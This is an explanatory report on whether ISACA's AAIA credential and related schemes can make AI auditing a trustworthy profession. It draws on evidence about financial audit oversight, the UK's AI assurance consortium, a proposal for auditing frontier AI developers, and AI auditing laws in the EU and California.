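Common standards make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. When Belgium moved to more rule-based standards for financial audits, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. But Raji and colleagues also warn that very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of exercising judgement, which matters most in unusual cases.

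Some of their best evidence comes from inspections of financial auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors check whether accounting firms follow professional rules and standards. One study found that the inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Another found that auditors subject to inspection did better work than foreign companies' auditors whom the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect.

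These findings support checking the audits themselves, but the AAIA's requirements include no such check. ISACA tests candidates once, samples holders' continuing education records and can investigate breaches of its ethics code. An AAIA holder could do poor audits for years without ISACA noticing, unless somebody complained.

The evidence on state licensing is mixed. Several studies found that tightening or loosening the requirements for US CPAs had no meaningful effect on their quality. Stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes, and studies of teachers conflict. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that accreditation through a professional organisation may be better for AI auditors. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of services, and they expect demand for AI audits to grow. They also doubt that government agencies have the capacity to inspect AI systems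 themselves, and note that regulators could still oversee a professional scheme.

That is a good argument for giving a body such as ISACA a role, but a weaker one for the AAIA's entry rule. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, few of whom hold an audit or accounting credential. The CPA studies are also a reason to doubt that stricter entry requirements produce better auditors.

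### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government estimated that 524 companies were selling AI assurance in Britain, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but it could not tell how good their work was. It also found the quality of existing AI assurance certifications difficult to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

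A foreign certifier may be accredited in its own country, so a lack of UKAS accreditation is a less serious flaw than it sounds. The complaint about quality applies more strongly to the AAIA, because ISACA does not publish a pass rate for it.

The government compared three ways to improve quality:

| Option | How it would work | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Individuals show that they have the necessary skills and qualifications | Firms can show clients that their staff are competent | Nobody has settled which skills the work requires |
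| Certify processes | A quality mark covers a method, such as a bias audit | Clients get a more consistent service | Methods are still changing, and certification is slow and costly |
| Accredit firms | UKAS assesses whether a firm is competent and impartial | Firms gain a recognised mark of credibility | Services vary widely, and few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to start with people, mainly because it judged the market too immature for certifying methods or for accreditation. Many assurance firms combine several methods to suit each client, so certifying one method might give little information about the service as a whole. The government also feared that certifying methods now would imply a consensus that does not exist. It pointed to early accreditation work by UKAS on organisations that certify AI management systems, but considered the scope of such efforts limited.

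Even for people, the government wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first, rather than an immediate exam, and thought a regulated industry body might be premature. It also distinguished certification, which shows knowledge of a subject, from registration, in which an authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against professional standards. The AAIA is closer to certification, so it would not meet the standard the government describes for registration.

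The UK government suggested starting with auditing because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance and particularly important for independent checks. Auditors would then form one specialism within a wider profession. This supports ISACA's choice of auditing for its first AI certification, but not the way ISACA tests candidates.

The British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, researched what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance audits need more leadership and strategy, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Assurance firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and often of little practical use. The research found no clear and accessible route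 into AI auditing. ISACA has since provided one, but only for people who are already auditors or accountants.

### The consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out the plan, initially for one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The core group also includes two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. ISACA is not in the core group, but the consortium has observers whom BCS does not name.

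In the first year, the members are due to produce:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners
- requirements for the information that assurance providers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the British approach compatible with those of other countries
- recommendations on how to turn the work into a formally recognised profession, including whether to certify or register people.

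BCS's account of the consortium presents all of these as work still to be done. At the launch, the trade association techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the field had no agreed competency framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. It thought auditing was likely to be the first subject for certification.

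BCS has an interest in the outcome. It had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and when the government published the roadmap, BCS said it reflected "long-standing recommendations from our members". O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reported that its deputy president was still making the case in September 2026. A register run by BCS could compete with ISACA's credential or accept it as partial evidence of competence. The roadmap allows for the second, because it says a future scheme must consider existing certifications in related fields, including internal auditing.

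### A tougher scheme for leading AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a more demanding role in *Frontier AI Auditing* for auditors of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. These auditors would verify the companies' claims about safety and security, using confidential material such as staff interviews and records of how a model was trained.

The proposal has a foundation tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, evaluating what a model can do, and alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended). Organisations could gain accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality controls. People without the credential could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and learn from experienced auditors.

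Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, examine the quality of audits, and be able to fine auditors or revoke their credentials. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat the work.

| | Proposed scheme | AAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Audits of leading AI developers | Audits of AI in any organisation, and use of AI in audits |
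| Entry | No fixed rule; academic researchers are a target group | Active audit or accounting credential |
| Specialist knowledge | Separate endorsements | None beyond the single exam |
| Who can be recognised | Individuals and organisations | Individuals |
| Checks on finished audits | By an oversight body | None required |
| Status | Recommendation | In operation since May 2025 |

The AAIA covers much the same ground as the foundation tier, but far less than the specialist endorsements. A holder would need much more training to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But most organisations do not build such models. A bank that wants to audit a credit-scoring system needs an auditor who understands lending and bias, so it would be unfair to criticise the AAIA for omitting biosecurity.

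The two schemes also draw on different groups. Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers, who often have the technical skills but little auditing experience. ISACA starts with auditors and accountants and tests their knowledge of AI. Both are reasonable ways to increase the number of AI auditors, and an audit team might benefit from including people from both groups.

### Can a profession exist without agreed standards?

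Auditors compare what they find with stated criteria, and for AI those criteria are often missing. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on auditing how the parts of an AI system interact with each other, with other systems and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. At most two of these (fewer than 5 percent) referred to an established standard or certification. More than half specified no explicit role for an auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach to auditing. Together, they contained more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities.

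Davis and colleagues note that outside auditors working under the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification must complete training in a specific quality standard, but the auditors described in most of the 58 documents have no comparable standard to train in.

The review covers only one kind of AI audit, and Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, before the AAIA existed. About two thirds of the documents proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The figures therefore describe a young research field better than they describe the work of audit firms in 2026.

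Some agreement is also emerging about what AI robustness audits should cover. These audits check whether a system keeps working acceptably when conditions change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners strongly supported 41. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits, and the requirements don't specify how well a particular system has to perform to pass.

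Defenders of credentials can reply that auditors need competence and ethics even while standards are changing, and that a profession gives them a way to develop better standards. The British government chose to build the profession first for this reason. But its worry about certifying methods too early also applies to exams. A multiple-choice question with one best answer assumes that experts agree on the answer. They probably do for long-established practices, such as recording who approved a change to a model. For newer problems, such as how much testing a language model needs, an exam could make one certifier's opinion look like settled knowledge.

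### One auditor or a team?

Few people know enough about machine learning, law, security, auditing and the relevant industry to assess an AI system alone. Nearly two thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed described joint audits, with an average of three auditing roles per document. In one example, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reviewing every case in which a medical AI system had failed.

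This weakens the case for a credential that claims to certify a complete AI auditor, but not for one that certifies a team member. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. The client would still need to know whether the team had the right mix of skills, which is a good reason to assess organisations as well as individuals.

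### Access and independence

A competent auditor may still be unable to do the job. Raji and colleagues regard poor access to data and systems as the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They cite HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. An auditor it hired reviewed the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Documentation may also be poor. Verma, Padh and Thelisson report in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that developers often treat it as optional and time-consuming.

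The AAIA also does not change who pays an auditor, which can affect what the auditor reports. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the firms they audited paid them. Many AAIA holders may also work for the organisation whose systems they audit. Internal audits can be useful to that organisation, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

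A profession could help with both problems if its members acted together. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. An auditor who did this alone might lose the client to a more accommodating auditor. If all qualified auditors would lose their credential for breaking this rule, the company would gain much less by switching. But as long as companies can hire auditors without the AAIA, the threat of losing it gives ISACA little power over the market.

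### The certifier's own incentives

ISACA earns money from the people it certifies, so it has an interest in attracting more of them. It also decides who is eligible, and since the launch it has widened the entry rule to accept qualifications from additional accountancy bodies. This does not show that ISACA lowered its standards, because those qualifications are demanding.

ISACA doesn't have a simple incentive to pass everyone, either. A candidate who fails and retakes the exam pays the full exam fee again, which is far more than the application and annual fees ISACA collects from one who passes. In the long run, ISACA also needs employers to respect the credential. The greater risk is that it will exaggerate what the credential proves or how much people need it, as some of its launch material did. Published pass rates and outside accreditation would reduce that risk. BCS, or any other professional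 body that charged for registration, would face the same conflict of interest.

### Does any law require a qualification?

Some laws and standards control who may audit AI, but mostly by vetting organisations rather than individuals. Under the EU's AI Act, certain high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 makes bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems responsible for the competence of their auditors. An AAIA might help an auditor demonstrate competence to such a body, but the body would still have to make its own judgement. In Britain, UKAS has formed a technical committee to define good certification of AI management systems.

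British organisations are largely free to choose who does their AI assurance. BCS says that no single regulatory requirement determines who within an organisation is responsible for it, and that the work often falls to a mix of risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams.

California has gone further. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that their sponsors had amended to work together. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

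Registration under California's AB 1405 is much closer to licensing than anything ISACA can offer, because it will carry a legal right to do the work. It is not yet clear how much registration will show about an auditor's skill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that combined enrolment with minimum standards for AI audits. Xinhua mentions no exam, degree or professional certificate as a condition of registration under the final law.

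OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A separate state regime could be awkward for an international credential such as the AAIA, whose exam outline names no particular law. From 2029, an AAIA holder who has not joined California's register will not be able to carry out covered audits there.
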